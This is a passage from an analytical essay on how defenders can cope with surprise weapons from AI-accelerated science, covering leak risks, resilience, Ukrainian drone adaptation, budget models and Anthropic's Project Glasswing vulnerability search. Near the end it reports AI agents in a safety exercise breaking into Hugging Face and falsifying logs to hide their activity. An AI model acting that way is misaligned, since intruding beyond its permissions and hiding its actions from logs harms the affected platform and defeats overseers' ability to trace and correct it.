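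Rocketry is a good example of a discovery that its own country neglected. General Curtis LeMay complained in *The Ultimate Weapon is Foresight*, a 1962 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the United States did little with the work of the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard until after the Second World War. The German army reviewed work by Goddard and others in 1930 and decided to start a rocket program. Its engineers later built the V-2.

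An AI search could make leaders even more skeptical. If the facility reported hundreds of possible threats a week and nearly all were false alarms, officials would learn to ignore it. The facility would need strict rules for deciding which results deserved attention, but with strict rules it would also discard some real warnings.

### Helping the rival by accident

A search for dangerous weapons may also produce one that the rival would not have found alone. The American atomic bomb project began partly out of fear of Germany. Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build a bomb. John and Stein criticize Roosevelt for starting with a study costing $6,000 a year and losing two years before he acted decisively. But Germany never came close to a bomb. The American project produced one, and Soviet spies obtained its design.

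Whether a search is worth this risk depends on how likely the rival is to make the discovery anyway. Let r be that chance, and let k be the chance that a discovery by the defender leaks. If the defender makes the discovery, the rival's overall chance of getting the weapon becomes:

r + (1 − r) × k

Suppose k is 20 percent and early discovery lets the defender prepare a countermeasure that halves the damage from an attack. Assume also that the rival attacks if it gets the weapon, and that an attack without a countermeasure does 100 units of damage.

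| Chance that the rival finds it alone | Expected damage if the defender does not look | Rival's chance if the defender finds it | Expected damage if the defender finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 92% | 46 |
| 10% | 10 | 28% | 14 |

The discovery cuts the expected damage by almost half in the first case but increases it in the second, where the extra risk of a leak outweighs the benefit of preparing. With these assumptions, looking for the weapon reduces the expected damage only if the rival's chance of finding it on its own is above about 17 percent. If the weapon has no countermeasure, the defender gains nothing unless the discovery lets it deter an attack in some other way.

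This complicates the case for anticipation. A search helps most with weapons that a rival is already likely to develop, which planners can often foresee. It is most dangerous when it uncovers strange and unlikely weapons that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

Leaks would also be a serious problem at a facility like the one Generous and colleagues propose. The facility would collect many ways of defeating American systems in one place, in digital files that a spy could copy. Even a rival that learned only that a method worked, without the details, would know where to concentrate its research.

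A rival might also respond to the search before anyone found anything. It could not easily tell whether a large secret facility was looking for threats or for weapons to use, and it might build its own to be safe. The Los Alamos proposal would search for both. Generous and colleagues also suggest preparing a wide variety of new ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has already developed but chosen not to deploy, and they admit that this could lead to a destabilizing arms race.

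Fear of falling behind can quickly lead to an arms race, as it did after Sputnik. Many Americans believed the Soviet Union had a large lead in missiles, but this "missile gap" turned out not to exist. According to Lehman, the US nuclear stockpile grew from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967. Sputnik was not the only cause of this growth, and the Soviet missile program was real, but the Americans were reacting partly to a threat they had exaggerated.

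### The case for looking anyway

Supporters of exploratory research reply that refusing to look for new weapons doesn't stop a rival from looking. Handel drew this lesson from Germany's ban on chaff research. If rivals are already running AI searches, as Generous and colleagues guess, r may be high, as in the first row of the table, although a rival that is searching may still be unlikely to find one particular weapon.

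Governments can also separate research from production. In a statement that Air University Review printed after Heilmeier's essay, Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, said the country should explore new technologies but be strong enough to refuse to produce inefficient ones. He was concerned about waste, but a government could apply the same rule to dangerous weapons. For example, it could study a new kind of missile enough to design a defense without ever building the missile.

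This separation works less well for software. A team that finds a serious flaw in a computer system and writes a program to prove the flaw is real may already have most of a working weapon. But if the flaw is in the defender's own system, the team can often repair it, and a leak does much less harm once everyone has installed the repair.

The case for looking is strongest when the defender searches for weaknesses in its own systems and can fix what it finds. It is weaker for submarines, because a repair might take ten years and the discovery could help a rival at once. A navy would still want to know about the weakness so it could start work on a replacement or rely less on submarines, but it would need to keep the discovery secret for most of those ten years.

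## Can general adaptive capacity replace specific defenses?

A navy can search its submarines for weaknesses and still miss the one a rival finds. It could instead spend some of the money preparing to fight on after losing several submarines, whatever sank them. Spare crews, dispersed bases and extra shipyard capacity would help against a new sensor or a new torpedo. If general measures like these worked well enough, a defender would not need to predict what AI-accelerated science might give its rivals.

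### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation and resilience as ways of coping with danger in *Trial Without Error* (1979), which he wrote as a letter to a magazine four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it before it does harm, for example by inspecting a reactor for faults. Resilience is the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur, for example by turning to other power stations when a reactor shuts down.

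His case for resilience is largely about limited resources. People can imagine far more dangers than ever occur, so a society that guards against all of them uses up what it would need to deal with the one that does. He also thought this work tends to end up in a few large organizations, which respond late and all in the same way. Accidents then become rarer, but an unexpected one is more likely to be catastrophic.

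Wildavsky wanted to keep some anticipation. He wrote that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond. He thought a country should guard against the most likely and most dangerous events and deal with the rest as they came. For energy, he recommended a variety of sources. If a change in climate made solar power less reliable, for instance, a country that also had nuclear power could make up the difference.

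He expanded the argument in a 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*. The sociologist James Short reviewed it in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) and summarized its main rule, which is that anticipation is the better strategy only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise, they should rely more on resilience. Several of the wartime surprises fit this rule.

| Can the defender predict it? | Does the defender know a remedy? | Wildavsky's advice | Military example |
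|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Anticipation | A known missile and an interceptor that can stop it |
| Yes | No | More resilience than anticipation | The V-2 rocket in 1944 |
| No | Yes | More resilience than anticipation | Chlorine gas in 1915, which chemists knew how to neutralize |
| No | No | Resilience | An unknown weapon based on unfamiliar science |

An unknown weapon belongs in the last row, so under the rule, resilience is a better choice than guessing. But resilience may still not be enough, and it would not have been enough against the atomic bomb.

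The book's argument also depends on errors being small. Under Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice", the parts of a system have to take risks and sometimes fail so that the whole can learn to adapt. He recommended sampling the unknown in small doses. A country can do this with a new drug or a new type of power plant, because it decides how many people to expose at first. It can't control the size of a rival's first attack, and the rival may wait until it has enough weapons for a full-scale one.

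Short thought the book went too far in preferring resilience. He pointed out that governments had made people safer partly by anticipating danger, for example by monitoring public health. He also thought Wildavsky put too much weight on practical experience and too little on basic science, which lets people make predictions about things they have not yet tried. Basic science is useful before anyone knows which threat will come, so it lies somewhere between a specific defense and a general reserve.

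### Limiting the effects of surprise

In *Transformation and Strategic Surprise* (2005), the British strategist Colin Gray also argued from military history that the enemy controls whether a surprise happens, but the defender largely controls how much harm it does. He concluded that defense planners should worry less about avoiding surprise and more about limiting its effects.

Advance warning of an attack does not always decide its outcome. In June 1917, the British shelled the German lines at Messines, in Belgium, for more than two weeks before they attacked, so the Germans knew what was coming. The explosion of 19 mines and the heavy final bombardment still stunned the Germans long enough for the British to take their objectives. In 1941, Germany surprised the Soviet army and inflicted huge losses, but the Soviet Union was so large that it had time to recover.

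Gray proposed that planners aim for "minimum regrets". They can't choose exactly the right forces for an unknown future, but they can try to keep their mistakes small. For example, a country might regret having bought too few missile defense batteries, but it would have much more to regret if it had bought none and an enemy took advantage.

He made an exception for a large nuclear attack, after which the defender might have nothing left to recover with. He also thought the United States was unlikely to suffer a serious technological surprise, because it invested heavily in research and had many different weapons. But the United States was well ahead of every other country in 2005, and his judgment would be much less reassuring for a country whose rival had faster AI research.

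The Pentagon had announced that planners must treat surprise as the norm, which Gray considered about as useful as telling people to expect the unexpected. Mark Cancian's advice in War on the Rocks is more practical. He wants the military to keep a large "tool box" of different weapons and units. If an enemy finds a way to disable some of them, commanders can use others instead of developing replacements in the middle of a war.

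In 1943, the US Eighth Air Force had no fighters with enough range to escort its bombers deep into Germany. Its commanders believed that heavily armed bombers could reach targets there without escorts. In the raids on Schweinfurt and Regensburg, it lost 120 bombers, about 20 percent of the attacking force. At that rate, it would have lost about half of the force in three operations. It had to pull back until it had long-range fighters.

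A varied arsenal costs more to maintain than a uniform one, because each type of weapon needs its own spare parts and trained crews. Variety also protects only against failures that do not affect every type. If an army has six kinds of guided bomb that all navigate by GPS, a GPS jammer can disrupt all six.

Cancian adds that people need to be able to carry on after a shock. He quotes the historian Marc Bloch, a French staff officer in 1940, who wrote that his superiors thought everything was lost and so accepted the loss. The French army had kept fighting after comparable setbacks in 1914. Because of this concern with recovery, Cancian's research project was renamed from "avoiding surprise" to "coping with surprise". The resulting study, CSIS's *Coping with Surprise in Great Power Conflicts*, explores a range of possible wars instead of trying to predict one.

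### What general capacity consists of

Each component of general adaptive capacity limits a different kind of damage, and each can fail.

| Component | What it limits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | Losses from a single strike | The weapon can reach every site at once |
| Reserves and stockpiles | Shortages while factories catch up | The weapon makes that type of equipment useless |
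| Variety of weapons and units | Loss of a whole function, such as air defense | All the systems depend on the same thing |
| Backup communications and practice in using them | Confusion after the first attack | Nobody with authority survives |
| Spare production | The length of shortages | The weapon destroys the factories |
| Fast learning | Repeated losses to the same method | Nobody understands the weapon |
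| Fast fielding | Delay between designing a countermeasure and using it widely | No countermeasure exists |

The benefit of dispersal is the easiest to quantify. An enemy that can destroy three airfields on the first day will eliminate 75 percent of an air force spread evenly over four fields, but only 7.5 percent of one spread evenly over forty.

Dispersal, reserves, variety and backups help a defender hold out longer, while spare production capacity, learning and fast fielding mainly shorten its response time. A country that can hold out for 60 days but needs 90 days to field a countermeasure can close the gap by adding 30 days of reserves or by responding 30 days faster, whichever is cheaper. Finkel's advice to armies concentrates on learning and flexibility, but these would not have helped France in 1940 without more time.

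The Defense Science Board's *Enhancing Adaptability of U.S. Military Forces* (2011) examined why the Pentagon responded so slowly. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan adapted very well because their lives depended on it, but the offices that supplied them did not, because those offices rewarded staff for following procedures. The Pentagon had set up more than 20 organizations to buy urgently needed equipment, and the board wanted each military service to have just one, with 20 to 50 experienced people.

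The board also recommended fielding equipment that met 60 to 80 percent of the need and improving it later. Suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles a month. A defender could field a jammer after four months that stops 60 percent of them, or wait 14 months for one that stops 95 percent. Over the first 14 months, 1,400 missiles will get through if the defender waits, compared with 800 if it fields the weaker jammer.

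Submarine sonar is the board's best example. In the early 1990s, American submarines could not detect some of the quieter submarines other countries were building, and the Navy took an average of 12 years to develop and install each new sonar capability. It then switched to commercial computers and an open architecture, whose common standards let parts from different suppliers work together. After that, it could upgrade the software every two years and the hardware every four. It needed a third as much development funding, and processing capability grew 12-fold between 1997 and 2004.

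The old sensors stayed on the hulls, and better software extracted more information from them. A submarine designed for 42 years of service can therefore be more adaptable than its age suggests, since a navy could replace its sonar computers about ten times on a four-year cycle. New computers would not make the hull quieter, so they would help the crew find other submarines more than hide from them.

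Some general capacity costs very little. After September 11, 2001, the Pentagon was short of people who spoke the languages it suddenly needed. Through a single survey of its members, it found far more language skills than it had known about. The Defense Science Board recommended a wider inventory of skills that would include reservists, retirees and people in industry. Such a list could also help a government find the few scientists who understood a new weapon.

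The board looked at 11 major exercises and found only one that made commanders work under realistically degraded conditions, such as the loss of some satellites or computer networks, so most senior staffs had practiced large operations mainly with everything working.

### Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines depended on years of preparation as well as a fast response. Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome on January 11, 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and US government researchers had settled on their vaccine's design. Britain authorized a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on December 2, 326 days after the genome was published, and the United States followed on December 11.

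Researchers could design the vaccines so quickly because they already knew a great deal about coronaviruses. Two others had caused deadly outbreaks, SARS from 2002 and MERS from 2012. Scientists studying them had learned which protein on the virus a vaccine should imitate and how to keep that protein in the right shape. Other scientists had spent decades working out how to make medicines from messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for building proteins. A company with this technology could adapt a vaccine to a new virus by changing the instructions.

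Most of the 326 days went into testing. Companies had to recruit tens of thousands of volunteers, then wait until enough of them had caught the disease to show whether the vaccine worked. Governments saved time by paying for doses and factories before they had the results. Using AI to speed up the design stage would hardly have helped, because that stage took only two days.

The response also succeeded partly because the virus turned out to be a manageable target. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s and have studied it intensively since, but they still have no vaccine. Money and fast organization can speed up the development of a countermeasure, but they can't guarantee that one is possible.

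In 2021, the G7 group of rich democracies backed the 100 Days Mission. Its aim for vaccines is to have one ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, plans to do this by developing prototype vaccines for the main families of viruses that infect people, so that researchers would only have to adapt a prototype. Trial networks and factories would also be ready in advance.

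Countries had reported about 170,000 deaths from Covid-19 by the Mission's deadline, the hundredth day after the genome's publication, and about 1.5 million by day 326, when the first vaccine was authorized. Nearly 90 percent of these deaths therefore came after the deadline. A faster vaccine would have prevented only some of them, since it takes months to produce and administer billions of doses.

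The Mission would probably work best against a relative of a virus that scientists have already studied. Its prototypes cover far more threats than one finished vaccine does, but they still depend on a list of virus families.

Measures against airborne disease need even less information. Ventilation and filters remove particles from the air whatever organism is in them, respirators keep people from inhaling them, and ultraviolet light can inactivate many kinds of airborne microbes. In a well-mixed room with a constant source of particles, the level eventually reached is:

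concentration = particles released per hour ÷ (room volume × air changes per hour)

Raising the supply of clean air from two air changes an hour to six cuts the concentration of airborne particles to a third. A respirator that lets through 5 percent of particles reduces what its wearer inhales to a twentieth. Together, the two measures would reduce exposure to a sixtieth. Poorly fitting respirators let through many more particles, and the chance of infection may not fall in the same proportion as exposure.

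These measures can work on the first day, before anyone has identified the organism, but only if the equipment is already in place. Many hospitals ran short of masks in early 2020. The measures would also do little against a disease that spread through drinking water or mosquito bites. Because they are general only within one class of threat, planners still have to decide which classes to cover.

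### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best current test of fast adaptation against an enemy that also adapts. In 2022, Russia began launching thousands of Shaheds, cheap propeller-driven attack drones of Iranian design. Ukraine did not have enough air defense missiles to shoot them all down, so it looked for cheaper defenses.

In April 2024, Brave1, a state organization that supports Ukrainian defense companies, held a competition for drones that could intercept other drones. According to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026), Brave1 asked for interceptors that could engage targets flying at up to 150 kilometers an hour and that companies could mass-produce. Dozens of companies and volunteer groups took part. About 450 Ukrainian companies now focus on making drones, and this industry is a good example of general adaptive capacity.

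Ukraine's interceptors worked. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) reports that a typical one costs around $2,300 and that Ukraine's interception rate peaked at around 95 percent. Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May 2026, so even at that peak rate about 375 would have got through. Ukraine's experience was also useful abroad. After Iranian drones penetrated expensive American air defenses in the Persian Gulf, Ukrainian specialists and interceptors went to help protect US bases.

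Russia responded by building faster drones. Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks* cites Ukrainian military data showing that Russia launched about 450 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and about 2,850 in August. In early July, Ukraine invited manufacturers to test new interceptors. Many were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometers an hour, and some crashed.

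Iran had publicly displayed a jet-powered Shahed in November 2023, more than two years before Russia used such drones on this scale, but Ukraine's interceptors were still specific defenses against slow drones. The older Shaheds flew at up to 200 kilometers an hour, and Moskalenko (2026), in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, explains that an interceptor had to be only about 30 kilometers an hour faster to catch one. He estimates that the new interceptors must reach at least 450 kilometers an hour. He puts the jets' top speed at over 800, so even these interceptors would catch a jet only when it turned or slowed down to save fuel. Most of the drones in the Reuters figures flew more slowly, since the figures cover speeds of 240 to 500.

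On October 1, ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) described defenses that were struggling to keep up. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, reports that by early December the interception rate for jet drones had risen to 77.4 percent, from 50–60 percent at the start of the summer, according to Ukraine's General Staff. At the earlier rates, between 1,140 and 1,425 of August's 2,850 drones would have got through, compared with about 640 at the later rate.

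Both sides have reasons to exaggerate their results, and outsiders cannot easily check the figures. The figures still give a rough idea of how long each change took.

| Change | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine builds up interceptor drones | About 2 years, from April 2024 to spring 2026 | Up to about 95% of older drones shot down |
| Russia expands its use of jet drones | 2 months, from June to August 2026 | About six times as many launched each month |
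| Ukraine improves its defense against jet drones | About 5 months, from early summer to early December 2026 | Interception rises from 50–60% to 77.4% |

These periods are longer than analysts often estimate for this war. The drone expert Samuel Bendett, quoted by the American policy institute CEPA, concluded that the two sides develop new drones and defenses in a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko put it at typically a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Both men may be right about individual changes, such as a new radio frequency or a software update. But Ukraine took between five months and two years to change the performance of its whole national defense, because companies had to mass-produce the new equipment and crews had to learn to use it.

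Ukraine still needed specific defenses despite its general capacity to adapt. That capacity let it build one against slow drones and start on another when the first stopped working, but cities suffered heavy damage in between. Attacks on the capital killed 17 people on August 20 and the night before, according to the Kyiv Independent.

Ukraine could not adapt equally well to every weapon. Its drone makers have not found a cheap substitute for the advanced missiles that intercept ballistic missiles, and Ukraine remains short of them. Muchitsch calls this shortage the country's most dangerous gap. A company that can redesign a small drone in weeks can't necessarily build a missile that hits another missile. If a rival's new weapon calls for skills or factories that a country lacks, its ability to adapt quickly in other fields may not help much.

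Interceptor drone operators have to see the target through a camera, which is much harder in cloud, fog and rain. Ukraine therefore needs other kinds of air defense even against drones it knows well, as Cancian's tool box would suggest.

A defender also has to compare its speed of adaptation with the enemy's. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign policy research center in London, proposes treating time as a separate dimension of war, in which the advantage goes to the side that turns battlefield experience into new tactics and equipment faster. Ukraine's five-month improvement was quick by most armies' standards, but Russia had increased its launches sixfold in two months.

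### Dividing a budget

A simple model can show how a defender might divide its money between specific and general measures. It is an illustration with invented numbers. The defender has 100 units to spend. It puts s units into specific defenses against known attacks and the remaining 100 − s into general measures. The loss from each kind of attack is:

known attack: 100 × e^(−0.04s − 0.02(100 − s))

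novel attack: 100 × e^(−0.02(100 − s))

Without any defense, either attack would cause a loss of 100. Each unit of specific defense reduces the loss from a known attack by about 4 percent and does nothing against a novel one. Each unit of general defense reduces both losses by about 2 percent. If a share q of attacks is novel, the expected loss from an attack is:

(1 − q) × known loss + q × novel loss

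Moving one unit from general to specific defense cuts the loss from a known attack by about 2 percent and raises the loss from a novel one by about 2 percent. The defender should keep moving money until the two terms in the formula are equal. For q below one half, this happens at:

s = 25 × ln((1 − q) ÷ q)

The result cannot exceed 100, and it reaches that limit when fewer than about 2 percent of attacks are novel. If half or more are novel, the best s is zero.

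| Share of attacks that are novel | Best specific spending | Expected loss with the best division | All specific | All general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 55 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 13.5 |
| 30% | 21 | 12.4 | 31.3 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 13.5 | 50.9 | 13.5 |

When 10 percent of attacks are novel, splitting the money between general and specific defenses clearly works better than spending it all on either. General measures replace specific ones completely only when at least half of all attacks are novel, which has not been true of any war described so far. If AI-accelerated science raised the share of novel attacks from 10 to 30 percent, the defender should cut specific spending from 55 units to 21.

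The average combines two very different losses. With 55 units of specific defense, a known attack causes a loss of 4.5 and a novel one a loss of about 41. A country that could not survive a loss of more than about 30 would have to limit specific spending to 40 units. In this example, that limit would protect it against ruin while raising its expected loss only from 8.1 to 8.5. Gray's principle of minimum regrets supports the same choice.

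Nobody knows the true value of q, and overestimating it and underestimating it increase the expected loss by different amounts. A defender that plans for 10 percent when the true share is 30 percent has an expected loss of 15.3, 2.9 more than necessary. One that plans for 30 percent when the true share is 10 percent has an expected loss of 10.0, 1.9 more than necessary. With these numbers, a planner who can't decide between the two estimates should lean somewhat toward general measures.

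A rival can also change q. If the defender spends anything on specific defense, a novel attack does more damage than a known one, so a rival with both available would choose the novel one. The defender's best reply is to spend everything on general measures, but the rival could then cause the same loss of 13.5 with cheap, familiar weapons.

### Where the model breaks

These results assume that general measures reduce the harm from a novel attack. If general measures have no effect on the new weapon, the loss from it is 100 however the defender divides the budget. The defender would then do best to spend the whole budget on defenses against known attacks. At q = 10 percent, its expected loss would be 11.6, of which 10 would come from the new weapon.

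Weak general measures are little better than useless ones. If each unit put into general measures reduced the loss from a novel attack by only 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent, the best division would put 83 units into specific defense, and the expected loss would be 11.5, barely below 11.6. A planner therefore needs to know how well general measures work as much as how likely a new weapon is.

The model's smooth curves are also unrealistic, because half of a backup communications network may be useless if the missing half includes the only link to the front. The model puts every purchase into one of two categories, although some of the most useful preparations belong to both. Coronavirus research, for example, did not protect anyone from a particular virus until researchers knew which one it was, and was of little use against anything except coronaviruses. If the model had a third category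 for such research, a defender would probably spend less on pure reserves.

A defender can partly test its general measures without knowing what the new weapon will be. In an exercise, it can switch off satellite navigation, declare a third of the airfields destroyed, and measure how much of the force still works. But the exercise only tests losses that the organizers thought to include, so it can't measure how the force would cope with a weapon that damaged something they had taken for granted.

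## What can a defender do when a rival invents faster than it can respond?

A country with good reserves can survive one new weapon while its engineers work on a countermeasure. It is in more trouble if the rival fields another new weapon before they finish. A simple rule relates the rival's speed to the defender's:

average number of unanswered weapons = new weapons per month × response time in months

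A weapon counts as unanswered from its first use until the defender has a working countermeasure in use at scale. According to Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, the average number of unanswered weapons equals the rate at which new ones come into use multiplied by the average time each goes unanswered. Similarly, if 10 customers enter a shop every hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop will contain five customers on average.

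All the numbers in the table below are assumptions. The defender learns of each weapon when the rival first uses it, so there is no warning time. (A defender that gets some warning can put its exposure into the rule instead of its response time.)

| Assumed case | A new weapon every | Response time | Average number unanswered | Share of the time with at least one unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
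| Starting point | 24 months | 6 months | 0.25 | 22% |
| Rival becomes four times faster | 6 months | 6 months | 1 | 63% |
| Defender then halves its response time | 6 months | 3 months | 0.5 | 39% |
| Defender responds four times faster | 6 months | 1.5 months | 0.25 | 22% |

The last column also assumes that the weapons arrive at random intervals. The share is then 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the average number of unanswered weapons.

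In practice, the two clocks that Generous and colleagues describe mean that a defender has to speed up as much as its rival just to keep its relative position.

The rule counts weapons but doesn't measure harm. Ukraine has kept fighting with incomplete defenses against several Russian weapons at once, but a single severe weapon with no defense against it may defeat a country. A planner should therefore worry more about an average of 0.25 weapons that could disable a nuclear deterrent than about an average of 1 slightly faster drone.

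The rule also assumes that the defender can work on every countermeasure at once. Suppose instead that it has one team, which needs six months to counter each weapon, and that the rival fields a new weapon every three months. Over two years, the rival will field eight weapons and the team will counter at most four. The backlog will keep growing as long as the rival keeps up this pace, so it will have no stable average.

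### A head start in software

Software security had this kind of problem in 2026. Defenders counter attacks through a software flaw with a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release it to the public. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reports that about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, received access through Project Glasswing. By then the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

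Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models soon and thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. It restricted the release to try to give defenders some warning time.

They used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May 22 status report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000, of which 400 were serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Claude model.

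Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it, and companies worldwide build products on it. By late May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

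Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, but its public register shows few. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has counted the entries several times. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes for 26,153 reported discoveries. About two months later, on November 2, Anthropic was claiming 37,966 discoveries, an increase of almost 12,000, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, and the register listed 217 fixes, an increase of 15.

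The 217 fixes amount to about 0.6 percent of the discoveries, but that figure understates the program's results because most of the discoveries were candidates that nobody had checked. Maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the 5,276 flaws left in the register after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn entries. The register also omits much of what partners repaired in their own code, such as Mozilla's 271 flaws, and, according to Anthropic, some patches that maintainers make without announcing them.

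Human review was the bottleneck. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which left the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and had analyzed 34 by November 6. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

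Some security experts doubt that the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. Garrity told Poireault's magazine that attackers were exploiting almost none of the flaws, though this could also mean that the head start worked or that attackers have not caught up yet. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the program a good publicity move and complains that Anthropic withholds the details. It also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, which is hard to reconcile with tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks.

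Attackers had started to use AI in this way by the summer. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google had confirmed the first case of real attackers using an AI-developed exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

### Using the time

How much a head start helps depends on how fast the defender can fix flaws. Suppose a country's software contains 10,000 serious flaws, its programmers can fix 500 a month, and it has six months before a rival gets a similar AI model. They will fix 3,000 flaws in that time. Doubling either the head start or the monthly rate would raise that to 6,000. Finding flaws faster would make no difference, because the programmers already have more than they can fix. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing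 them, fixing them and getting patches to users.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers. They can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, so every user has to install the patch before someone writes an attack that exploits the flaw. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, told TechTarget that a patch gives attackers a complete blueprint. His organization warned in April that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the near term, because companies had not designed their patching routines for so many flaws.

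Anthropic therefore also recommended precautions that do not depend on any particular patch, including stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed network logs. These are the software equivalent of dispersal and reserves because they limit what an intruder can do after getting in through a flaw that defenders have not found.

In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in July 2025, Richard Danzig, secretary of the navy under President Clinton, argued for moving early. AI automates both attacking and defending software, and experts disagree about which will gain more. Danzig thinks that in either case, whoever moves first has an advantage that is "significant but perishable". A country can use the advantage to repair its own systems before anyone attacks them. It can also hide ways of attacking in an opponent's systems and deter the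 opponent by threatening to use them.

Project Glasswing fits the first half of his description well, at least for companies that could repair their own code. Using a lead to repair flaws probably has a more lasting effect than using it to prepare hidden attacks, because a hidden means of attack works only until the opponent finds it, perhaps with its own AI model. A government that expects to lose its hidden weapons may also be tempted to use them while it can.

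Danzig criticized the US defense establishment for putting off action until much more powerful AI arrives. He compared this with a dispute in the 1990s, when he wanted the military to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some officers preferred to wait for a vaccine that protected against every possible biological weapon. The Nobel Prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg told them that such a vaccine was a fantasy. Waiting would have left the troops unprotected against a weapon planners already knew about.

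### Why hardware is harder

A company can copy a software patch at almost no cost and send it to millions of computers over the internet, while a navy has to modify its submarines one at a time in a shipyard.

Anthropic reported that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because this figure can't include flaws that are still unpatched. Even so, patching is much faster than making modest changes to a nuclear warhead, which Generous and colleagues say takes a decade, or about 260 times the reported two weeks.

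Suppose a rival finds a new way to defeat a weapon system every 24 months, and the defender needs 120 months to modify the system. Under the timing rule, the defender will face five unanswered methods at any time. If the rival finds one every six months, the defender will face 20. No realistic improvement in shipyards would bring either figure below one, so the defender would need other ways to protect itself.

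Testing and production also slow the rival down if its new weapon is physical. The most dangerous case is therefore a discovery in software or analysis, used against equipment that takes years to change. One example would be a better method of finding submarines in data from existing sensors. The defender can reduce the risk by moving more functions to computers it can upgrade, as the US Navy did with sonar.

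Ownership also affects how quickly software is repaired. Companies that used a public Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than the open-source maintainers did in a longer period. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies not having to go through volunteers. A military that needs a supplier's permission to change its software will have a similar delay.

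### Other ways to retaliate

A defender without a countermeasure may still be able to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Generous and colleagues think having a wide variety of ways to retaliate is safer than modifying present forces, because a breakthrough that defeated one method would be unlikely to defeat the others.

A varied force is harder to disable but does nothing to identify the attacker. A rational attacker would weigh what it stood to gain against the punishment it expected:

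expected punishment = chance of being identified × chance that the victim can retaliate × harm from retaliation

Suppose an attacker would gain 20 units from a successful attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If the victim has a 95 percent chance of identifying the attacker and a 90 percent chance of being able to strike back, the expected punishment is about 86 units, far more than the gain. If a new weapon is so hard to trace that the chance of identification falls to 20 percent, the expected punishment is only 18 units, and the attacker would gain by attacking even though the victim's forces are as strong as before.

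Today, a country that launched nuclear missiles could not expect to remain anonymous, because satellites detect launches and scientists can analyze the debris from an explosion. Generous and colleagues think AI might produce weapons that leave no comparable evidence of their source, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and diseases that spread for a long time before anyone notices them. An attacker might also use AI to fabricate evidence against someone else.

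An accident in July 2026 gave some idea of the problem. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Investigators traced the attack, but a state that wanted to hide its role would have planned more carefully.

A threat to retaliate is empty if an attack can destroy the forces that would carry it out, which is why Brodie wanted forces that could survive a first strike. The threat may also be hard to believe when the attack is small. For example, the United States could not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin, even though only the United States had nuclear weapons at the time.

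### Could AI expose submarines or perfect missile defense?

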